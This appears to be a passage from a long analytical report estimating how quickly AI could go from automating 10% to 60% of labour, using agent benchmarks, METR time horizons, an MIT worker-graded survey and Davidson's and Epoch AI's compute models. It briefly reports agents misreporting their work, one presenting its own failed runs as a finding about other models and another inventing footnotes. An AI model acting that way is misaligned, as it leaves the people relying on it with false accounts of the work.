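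APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law take an expert about two hours on average. Each task comes with a deliberately messy set of files, including duplicates and documents from unrelated projects, and the agent has to find what it needs without using the web. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain.

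| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote the tasks | Experts wrote the tasks |
| Typical output | Video, images, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People | People | AI |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
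| Best later score | 41.3% (November) | – | 75.5% (September) |

On APEX-Agents, the best score rose from 30% for Opus 4.6 in mid-February to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in late September, or 0.26 a month in log-odds. At that rate, going from 10% to 60% would take ten months. The Remote Labor Index rose by 0.24 a month over the same period, which implies eleven months. The two rates are surprisingly close for tests with such different content. However, Mercor's September leaderboard links to version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, so some of the rise may come from changes to the tasks or the agent software. Brand and Burnham had suspected that the original software, with its 79 separate tools, was holding models back.

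The pace of progress on GDPval is harder to estimate. Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on it in October 2025. If that meant winning or tying about half the time, the rise to 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro by mid-February was 0.3 a month, twice the pace of the index over that winter. GDPval has little room left to measure further progress. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs its own version in which an AI judge compares models with one another, but this only ranks the models and doesn't measure their success rate against people.

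### Why the same model scores 21% and 74%

Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents and 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap is 2.3 in log-odds, or almost nine months of progress at the rate scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising.

Project length doesn't explain the results within the index. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they took the professional and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. METR's time horizons, which rate a model by the length of task it can complete, are therefore a poor guide to how well models do this work. In July, the models still failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

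The kind of output probably matters more. Models work better with text than with images and sound, and many index projects also require them to operate graphical software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen.

An AI judge would often miss this, because catching it requires opening the 3D file and looking around. The Center tested an AI judge that it had tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. That error equals more than four months of progress, though the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. APEX-Agents may not have the same bias, because checking a legal memo for particular facts is easier than judging an animation.

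Which model scores best depends on the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 is still ahead on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

### Whether high scores would mean automated jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on all three tests wouldn't show that AI can do whole digital jobs. In each test, the agent gets one fixed set of instructions and returns a result. People at work ask questions, discover halfway through that the client wanted something else, and take account of company policies that aren't in the brief. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the information the task requires, so the agent doesn't have to work out what is relevant. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs the way coding agents have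 changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on three tasks from its own staff's work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, ran the test in February 2026, and the agents failed all three tasks. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, even after two rounds of comments, Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into the newsletter's publishing system but made up the footnotes. Ho put the chance of AI managing each task by the end of 2026 at 5% to 10%, and expected the chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

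Epoch AI repeated the exercise in October with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing, then reported the empty results as a finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models didn't meet the employee standard either.

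Meeting 65% of the requirements is much further from success than it sounds. If a task has ten requirements and AI has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten about once in 74 attempts. To meet all ten 10% of the time, it needs a 79% chance on each requirement, and to do so 60% of the time, it needs a 95% chance. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the share of usable work can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

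Hong and colleagues also left the one clear success out of Epoch AI's test, a basic chart-making task. They dropped it because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Counting it would put the success rate at roughly one task in twelve, close to the 10% threshold. With so few tasks, all from one organisation, the test is weak evidence of how high the success rate is and no evidence of how fast it has risen.

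Defenders of the benchmarks have some good arguments. Brand and Burnham themselves accept that a self-contained brief is fairly realistic for freelance work, and they expect AI that does better on these tests to be more useful in practice. Mowshowitz argues that the jump to 41.3% is enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do things that were previously impossible. The 10%-to-60% interval also concerns tasks, not whole jobs.

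But asking questions, planning and checking are also paid labour. Suppose they take up a third of the hours in digital jobs and AI makes no progress on them. AI would need a score of 15% on the remaining work to reach 10% of all the hours, and 90% to reach 60%. Going from 15% to 90% would take about fifteen months at the index's pace, or a little over eighteen months if better agent software would have doubled the launch score. If these tasks took up more than 40% of the hours, AI couldn't reach 60% until it learned to do some of them.

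## Whether capability reaches occupations together or one after another

Even if AI improves at a steady pace, the time it takes to go from automating 10% of labour to 60% depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty. If most tasks were about equally hard for AI, it would fail at nearly all of them for years and then learn to do most of them within months. If some were far harder than others, AI would take over a few at a time, and the transition could last decades.

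Nobody can directly observe how hard a task is for AI, so METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates difficulty from the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A group at MIT asked experienced workers to grade AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations, and found that the length of a task made surprisingly little difference to the grades.

### Difficulty measured in human time

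Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compiled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. Greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then had each AI attempt every task about eight times.

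They fitted a curve to each AI's results:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the AI spends on them, which is usually much less.

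Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, but among models from 2024 alone it doubled every 143 days. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 in January, the long-run doubling time barely changed, falling to 196.5 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week.

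Converting a doubling time into the interval between 10% and 60% automation requires knowing how task lengths vary. Suppose the median task takes an hour and task lengths are log-normally distributed (their logarithms form a bell curve). If the standard deviation is three doublings, about two-thirds of tasks take between seven and a half minutes and eight hours. A tenth take less than about four minutes and 60% take less than an hour and 42 minutes, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If AI can do a task once its horizon reaches the task's length, the interval is 32 months when the horizon doubles every seven months, and 18 months when it doubles every four.

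In general, the interval is 1.53 × the standard deviation in doublings × the doubling time:

| Standard deviation of task lengths | Distance from 10% to 60% | Interval at 7 months per doubling | Interval at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 1.5 doublings | 11 months | 6 months |
| 2.2 doublings | 3.4 doublings | 24 months | 14 months |
| 3 doublings | 4.6 doublings | 32 months | 18 months |
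| 5 doublings | 7.7 doublings | 54 months | 31 months |

The second row roughly matches the tasks in the MIT survey, where the shortest tenth take half an hour or less and the longest tenth take 25 hours or more.

These figures count each task once, regardless of length. Counting hours of work instead gives long tasks more weight. In the three-doubling example, if long tasks come up as often per worker as short ones, AI reaches both 10% and 60% of hours about six doublings later than it reaches those shares of tasks. The interval between 10% and 60% stays the same because this weighting doesn't change the spread of a log-normal distribution.

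Errors in the horizon itself often cancel out in the same way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how METR handles uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move both dates by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace, without changing the interval. But if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the human times on those tasks would be too short and the doubling time would be wrong, which could change the interval too.

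The recent doubling times are also harder to measure precisely than the older ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the old task set had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable before the task set was extended.

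### When length is a poor guide to difficulty

The calculation assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the example with a one-hour median, AI would go from 10% of tasks to about 37% almost at once, and getting from there to 60% would take most of the interval. If few tasks take less than half an hour, as in the MIT survey, this pattern makes little difference.

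Tasks that take people the same time can also differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR gave GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to make changes to METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The AI's results fitted the contractors' times, so a job that a regular employee finishes in an hour may be as hard for AI as a benchmark task of five hours or more.

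Whether AI can automate occupations together or one after another depends most on how its abilities differ between whole fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose half of all tasks are in a field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter than in the other half, and task lengths within each half have a standard deviation of three doublings. Going from 10% to 60% then takes 7.2 doublings, compared with 4.6 if there were no gap between the fields. At four months per doubling, that is 29 months instead of 18. AI would automate much of the easier field before it automated more than a little of the harder one.

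AI's success rate can vary widely between tasks within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, but that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and only about 25% of tasks involving complex code for running models. The gap between 25% and 79% is 2.4 in log-odds, nearly as large as the 2.6 between automating 10% and 60% of labour.

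Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At 80% reliability, the horizon inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, and Google's was about nine. Naam also estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from other benchmark scores. These were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

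A gap of that size is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, the gap delays both 10% and 60% automation by 20 months at the recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work grow much more slowly. If they took a year to double, the 4.6 doublings in the example would take 4.6 years instead of 18 months. The evidence for slower growth covers only June to October at OpenAI, and some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible. If one in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to score 80% overall.

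Capability may grow more slowly in work whose results are hard to check. Companies train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is easiest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work with less checkable results may not have seen the same acceleration. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kwa and colleagues had found that models improved at a similar rate on the messier half of their tasks, although they did worse on them.

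### What workers made of AI's answers

Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, covered far more of the economy. They began with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to pick out the 62.6% where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which removed purely physical work. They then had GPT-5 write realistic examples, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples, with answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

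People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded five AI answers to each example, without being told that AI had written them. They rated how a manager would see each answer on a scale from 1 to 9. Answers scoring 1 to 3 needed substantial or complete reworking, and those scoring 4 to 6 were useful after editing. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use unedited, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across 60,845 grades, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

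The workers also estimated how long each example would take a person. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these estimates and found that a task ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, so success would drop from 60% to about 53%. The slope is much steeper in METR's data, where the horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter than those for 50%, which implies a fall of about 2 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in length. Mertens and colleagues get 1.08 from METR's data, probably because they combine strong and weak models, but that is still four times the slope in their own data.

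AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding on tasks of a given length in the steep pattern, called "crashing waves", and more gradually in the shallow one, called a "rising tide". Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

The differences between occupations were also modest. The last column below shows how far behind installation and repair each group would be if success everywhere rose by 0.42 in log-odds a year, the pace that the study's results for the best models imply:

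| Job family | Average human time | Success rate | Time behind installation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 5 hours | 69.0% | – |
| Healthcare practitioners | 4 hours | 64.9% | 5 months |
| Office and administrative support | 3 hours | 63.9% | 7 months |
| Management | 17 hours | 56.0% | 16 months |
| Computer and mathematical | 20 hours | 55.6% | 16 months |
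| Legal | 10 hours | 49.8% | 23 months |

Repair work comes first only because the survey tested just the written parts of it. AI might explain how to diagnose a faulty boiler, but the survey didn't test whether it could replace the pump. The legal result is less certain than most because it rests on 600 grades, compared with 6,510 for management. Still, no job family is more than two years behind another, so the survey suggests that AI reaches occupations at roughly the same time for written work.

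The flat curve may partly reflect the design of the survey. An engineering job might take a week because the engineer has to find old drawings, ask colleagues what they need and redo the calculations when something changes. The survey reduced such a job to a 150-word brief and an answer of at most 700 words, which removes much of what makes it long. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test work involving files, software or repeated conversations. But they show that errors in the workers' time estimates are unlikely to explain the flat curve, since those estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. The Remote Labor Index also supports the finding, because success there didn't fall with length even though agents had to deliver complete projects.

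OpenAI's internal results, which cover only AI research, lie in between. If the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours and the 12-minute horizon at 80% success describe the same agents, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 1.3, which is much closer to METR's steep curve.

### How fast the average rises

The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Raising success from 10% to 60% means cutting failure from 90% to 40%, which is 1.17 halvings. At a constant halving time, that would take 2.6 to 3.3 years.

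However, the halving time isn't constant in their logistic model. They calculated it for the middle of the period they observed, when AI already succeeded on most tasks. The failure rate falls much more slowly when success is rare, and at 10% success it would initially be on course to halve in about 16 years. Rising from 10% to 60% success means gaining 2.60 in log-odds, which takes 6.2 years at 0.42 a year. A straight line at the observed 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year gives 5 to 6.3 years.

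The curve can't be right at the low end either. If models reached 60% in spring 2024 and had always followed the same trend, they would have reached 10% in early 2018, a year before GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds. Models must have covered the lower part of the range faster than the trend implies. If they first reached 10% in 2021, for example, the climb to 60% took a little over three years.

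These figures cover only tasks that already seemed suitable for a language model. If AI could do none of the other 37.4% of O\*NET tasks, it would need to succeed on 16% of the suitable ones to reach 10% of the total, and on 96% to reach 60%. At 0.42 log-odds a year, going from 16% to 96% would take more than 11 years.

The survey is better evidence of how evenly AI improves than of how fast it improves. None of its models came out after August 2025, and each answered a single written prompt. On the Remote Labor Index, where agents use software and can revise their work, the best score has since risen nearly eight times as fast, in log-odds, as in the survey.

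### Why gradual progress can still bring sudden automation

Mertens and colleagues expect broad progress to make automation gradual, and think AI is unlikely to overtake people across large groups of tasks in a single year. This follows if employers benefit from every increase in AI's average success rate, but it may not if they can't replace a person until AI reaches a certain standard.

Suppose employers will hand over a task only when AI gets it right 95% of the time. A rise in success from 60% to 80% then automates nothing, because someone still has to check every answer. With a flat curve, tasks of different lengths approach 95% slowly but pass it at nearly the same time. With a steep curve, AI masters each task quickly, but reaches the longer ones later. The table applies both patterns to the task lengths in the MIT survey, assuming for now that length is the only thing that makes one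 task harder than another:

| | MIT survey | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length | 0.27 | about 2 |
| Time for the horizon to double | 2.7 months | 4 months |
| Time for success on one task to go from 10% to 60% | 6.2 years | 17 months |
| Time for success on one task to go from 50% to 95% | 7 years | 20 months |
| Time for the share of tasks above 95% to go from 10% to 60% | 9 months | 14 months |

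The horizon doubles faster in the MIT survey because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small improvement in success corresponds to a large increase in task length. On the survey's trend, even the shortest tasks wouldn't pass 95% success until about 2029, and the longest would pass it in about 2032. Average success would rise by a few percentage points a year throughout, but the share of tasks that AI could do reliably would stay near zero for years and then go from 10% to 60% in nine months.

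But nine months is a minimum, because tasks also differ in ways that length doesn't capture. At the other extreme, AI might always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. The share of tasks it could do reliably would then equal its average success rate, and would take the same 6.2 years to rise from 10% to 60%. In a middle case, the log-odds of success on different tasks form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so when a typical task has a 60% chance of success, about two-thirds of tasks have a chance between 35% and 80%. The share of tasks with a chance above 95% would then rise from 10% to 60% in about three years, while average success rose from 81% to 94%.

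The MIT averages are consistent with both cases. An average of 60% could come from AI that succeeds 60% of the time on every task, or from AI that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Testing each model many times on the same example would help to show which is closer to the truth. METR has done this for software, and GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, which is closer to the second case. If office work is similar, the share of tasks that AI can do reliably will rise roughly in step with its average success rate, and Mertens and colleagues are right to expect gradual automation.

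Requiring a higher success rate doesn't necessarily lengthen the interval between 10% and 60% automation. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon doubles every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays both automation levels by about the same amount. If the fitted curves hold at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be 20 to 45 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of a working week would then have a 95% horizon of one or two hours. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

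The interval would be longer if employers required different levels of reliability. A marketing department might accept product descriptions that are right 80% of the time, because a bad one does little harm, while a hospital might insist on 99% for discharge instructions. Going from 80% to 99% is an increase of 3.2 in log-odds, which takes nearly eight years at the MIT survey's pace and almost two years at METR's. In the MIT survey, that wait is far longer than the gap between short and long tasks, so AI could improve evenly across all written work and still become good enough for different occupations years apart.

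## Models that turn computing power into a share of tasks

The tests and surveys above measure AI's progress directly, but each covers only part of the economy. Economic models can cover all cognitive work at once by assuming that AI's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it. The modeller guesses how much computing power AI would need to do a given share of tasks, then works out how soon developers will have it. On Davidson's best guesses, going from 10% to 60% of cognitive tasks takes about 1,000 times as much computing power. That increase would take six years at the average pace Davidson expected in 2023, and just under three at the pace that later measurements suggest. Both figures depend on an assumed relationship between computing power and the share of tasks AI can do, which nobody has observed.

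### What effective compute measures

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Developers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale by treating an algorithm that halves the operations as equal to a doubling of the hardware:

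effective compute = efficiency of the algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a company triples its spending, buys chips that do twice as much per dollar, and makes its algorithms five times as efficient. Its effective compute goes up thirtyfold, or by about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) justifies this approach with scaling laws, formulas that predict an AI model's performance from the resources used to train it. It also cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months as algorithms improved. Epoch AI argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute does. However, scaling laws don't specify which levels of performance correspond to automating 10% and 60% of labour, so the modeller has to guess.

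### How Davidson estimated the distance

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations to train, and AI able to do 20% of them would take 10^32. The difference, a factor of 10^4, is the effective compute gap. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The length of the interval depends more on the gap between the two compute requirements than on either requirement alone. As with METR's time horizons, an error that affected both requirements equally would shift the dates but not the time between them, as long as effective compute grew at a constant rate.

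| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What AI couldn't do in 2023 | Less than 9 | Gives only an upper limit |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 | Relies on an impression of two chatbots' predecessors |
| Spread between language benchmarks | More than 4 | Jobs vary more than language tests do |
| Brain size and intelligence | 1 to 2 | AI's strengths differ from people's |
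| Tasks with slow feedback | More than 5 | Assumes that AI must learn them by slow trial and error |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | Gives no number |

The upper limit comes from the largest training run of the time, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Davidson judged that even a run 300 times larger wouldn't produce AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. The 20% level must then lie above 10^27 operations, nine orders of magnitude below 10^36.

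GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might separate AI that can do 20% of tasks from AI that can do them all. Together, they would multiply training computation by about 90,000, or roughly five orders of magnitude.

A bolder argument uses brain size. In the data Davidson uses, people with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher. Extending that line to a brain ten times as large gives about 120 extra points, which Davidson thought would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much computing power to train, which puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. But an AI can be superhuman at arithmetic while weak at law, which is rarely true of a person. AI could therefore take over many tasks while still far from mastering the rest, which would make the gap wider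 than the brain comparison implies.

Slow feedback could widen the gap further. If AI can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds, but can learn others only by working for a month and seeing the result, each of the longer examples takes over 100,000 times as much computing power.

The last row of the table is instead a reason to expect a shorter gap. A firm may have to reorganise a job around AI before AI can do a fifth of it. If AI that can handle the reorganised work is nearly able to do the whole job, it will reach the 20% level late, which shortens the gap.

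In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer found serious faults in this evidence. Some of it concerns how AI improves within one field, when the question is how much harder some fields are than others. AI's progress from beginner to champion at the board game Go covers many levels at which nobody earns a living, and it doesn't show how much harder legal work is than Go. The reviewer also argued that several of the figures are minimums, so Davidson should have used the largest rather than one near the middle. If language tasks alone span more than four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error require another four, the full gap could exceed eight.

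I think the reviewer is right about the minimums. Four is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence for it doesn't rule out a gap twice as wide.

### How fast developers cross it

Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out any help AI gives to its own development. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, operations per dollar double about every three years at first and then faster, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles about every 2.2 years. Together, these add roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

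Developers can also devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to their biggest training run. Davidson expected this fraction to triple every year until it reached a limit, adding one order of magnitude in all. The other three orders of magnitude, at 0.4 a year, take about eight years, so the average speed over the whole gap is about half an order of magnitude a year.

Davidson was deliberately cautious in assuming that algorithms had been doubling in efficiency every two and a half years, since most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. Including AI's help with research shortens the eight years considerably.

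### GATE's straight line

Epoch AI's model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, uses a simpler curve. The share of tasks that AI can automate stays at its starting level until effective compute passes a threshold. It then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%:

- f(C) = f₀, if C is at or below T/10^Δ
- f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ)/Δ, if C lies between T/10^Δ and T
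- f(C) = 1, if C is above T

C is the effective compute behind the best AI, including a bonus for the extra computing it can use while working. T is the effective compute that would let AI do every task. Δ is the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the threshold and T. Epoch AI sets the starting share, f₀, so that spending on computing is the same share of world output in the model as in reality, rather than by directly measuring what AI can do.

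Each order of magnitude of computing power above the threshold adds (1 − f₀)/Δ to the share of tasks. Going from 10% to 60% takes 0.5 × Δ/(1 − f₀) orders of magnitude, provided the starting share f₀ is 10% or less. This is 50.5% of the gap Δ if f₀ is 1%, and 52.6% if f₀ is 5%.

For example, if the starting share is 1%, full automation requires 10^36 operations and the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI reaches 10% of tasks at about 10^30.5 operations and 60% at 10^33.6, a little over three orders of magnitude apart. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the share rises by a steady 18 percentage points a year, without the logistic curve's slow start.

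The gap has no agreed value, so *GATE* lets users try a wide range. It also suggests they could treat the threshold as the point where AI reaches 10% or 20% of tasks. If the threshold is 10%, the rise from 10% to 60% takes five-ninths of the gap.

The model leaves out the supply and quality of data, and it reduces all progress in algorithms to one number, even though an improvement may help large models more than small ones. Its list of tasks is fixed and doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. The model also assumes that only AI raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's outputs are not forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

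Epoch AI also assumes that every task becomes automatable once enough computing power and innovation accumulate, so its model can't represent a permanent limit on what AI can do.

### From 10% to 60%

Davidson's study doesn't report how much more computing power it takes to go from 10% to 60% of tasks, so the estimate here is extrapolated from its assumptions. The model assumes that going from 1% to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more computing power, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. If the share rises linearly with orders of magnitude within each range, going from 10% to 20% takes 10/19 of the first two, or 1.05, and going from 20% to 60% takes half of the other four, or 2. The total is 3.05 orders of magnitude.

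At half an order of magnitude a year, that increase takes 6.1 years. The interval also depends on when developers shift more of the world's chips into their biggest training run. If the whole shift happens between 10% and 60%, the interval is about five years. If the shift ends before AI reaches 10%, growth between 10% and 60% is only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and the interval is seven and a half years.

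More recent estimates put the growth of effective compute at about twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, because the computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. At that rate, the interval is 2.8 years.

This calculation takes the size of the gap from one set of measurements and the rate of progress from another, and the two may not be consistent. Davidson counted the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a factor of 300. But GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, and if algorithms were improving threefold a year, the step was closer to a factor of 1,200 with that improvement included. Two such steps make 6.1 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Widening the gap in the same proportion raises the interval from 2.8 years to about 3.5.

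The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve as well:

| Assumption about the curve | Distance from 10% to 60%, in orders of magnitude | Years at half an order a year | Years at twelvefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines through Davidson's points | 3.05 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| The curve in Davidson's own code | 3.03 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| GATE's formula with a gap of six | 3.03 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
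| Bell curve of task difficulty | 1.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Three of the last four orders go on the hardest fifth of tasks | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| The first 20% of tasks are as spread out as the rest | 4.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 |

The second row is a check on the first. Davidson's code places points on the curve in sevenths of the gap. AI can do 10% of tasks at 8.5 sevenths below the requirement for all tasks, and 50% at four sevenths below. A straight line between the 50% and 100% points puts 60% at 3.2 sevenths below. Going from 10% to 60% therefore covers 5.3 sevenths of a gap of four orders of magnitude, or 3.03 orders of magnitude. The third row also agrees, but only because its gap of six orders of magnitude comes from Davidson's distance between 1% and 100%.

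A viable alternative is a bell curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the compute required is normally distributed across tasks. A curve with four orders of magnitude of compute between 20% and 99% of tasks has 1.9 between 1% and 20%, so it fits Davidson's two distances almost exactly. But it makes the interval from 10% to 60% over a third shorter, because most tasks cluster in the middle and the few hardest take up much of the distance to 99%.

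The *Takeoff speeds report* compresses the lower part of its curve, although Davidson suspected that the stretch from 1% to 20% was at least as wide as the one from 20% to 100% (the last row of the table). In scenarios where full automation is relatively easy, a wide lower stretch would have implied that the AI of 2023 could already do much more than 1% of cognitive tasks, and AI companies' revenues were far too small for that. Davidson also argued that the size of the gap matters more than the exact shape of the curve.

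That is a good defence for the interval from 20% to 100%, because the gap measures that distance. It is much weaker for the interval from 10% to 60%, which starts outside the gap and ends halfway through it. The compression also means that harder final tasks make the early ones easier, which shouldn't happen. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than we thought, while the requirement for 20% stays the same. Davidson's curve stretches in both directions, so the requirement for 10% falls from 0.9 to 1.5 orders of magnitude below the requirement for 20%.

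Even so, the size of the gap affects the interval most. The distance from 10% to 60% is about three-quarters of the gap in Davidson's model. With a gap of one order of magnitude, the interval is eight and a half months at twelvefold annual growth. With a gap of eight orders of magnitude, it is 5.7 years, or 12 years at the slower pace. Davidson also ran thousands of simulations and threw out those in which AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks or 5% of research tasks. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which gives an interval of 2.3 years at twelvefold growth and five years at the slower pace.

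All of these figures cover cognitive tasks only. On McKinsey's split between physical and cognitive work, AI that could do no physical work would have to go from automating 15% of cognitive tasks to 92% to get from 10% to 60% of all labour. On Davidson's straight lines, this would take 4.1 orders of magnitude more computing power, or 3.8 years if computing power grew twelvefold a year.

### The 2025 update

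A 2025 update of Davidson's model changed two inputs. It raised the yearly growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to twelvefold, which is nearly three times as fast in orders of magnitude. It also estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Given a gap of six orders of magnitude in compute between automating 1% and 100% of tasks, the second change lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32.

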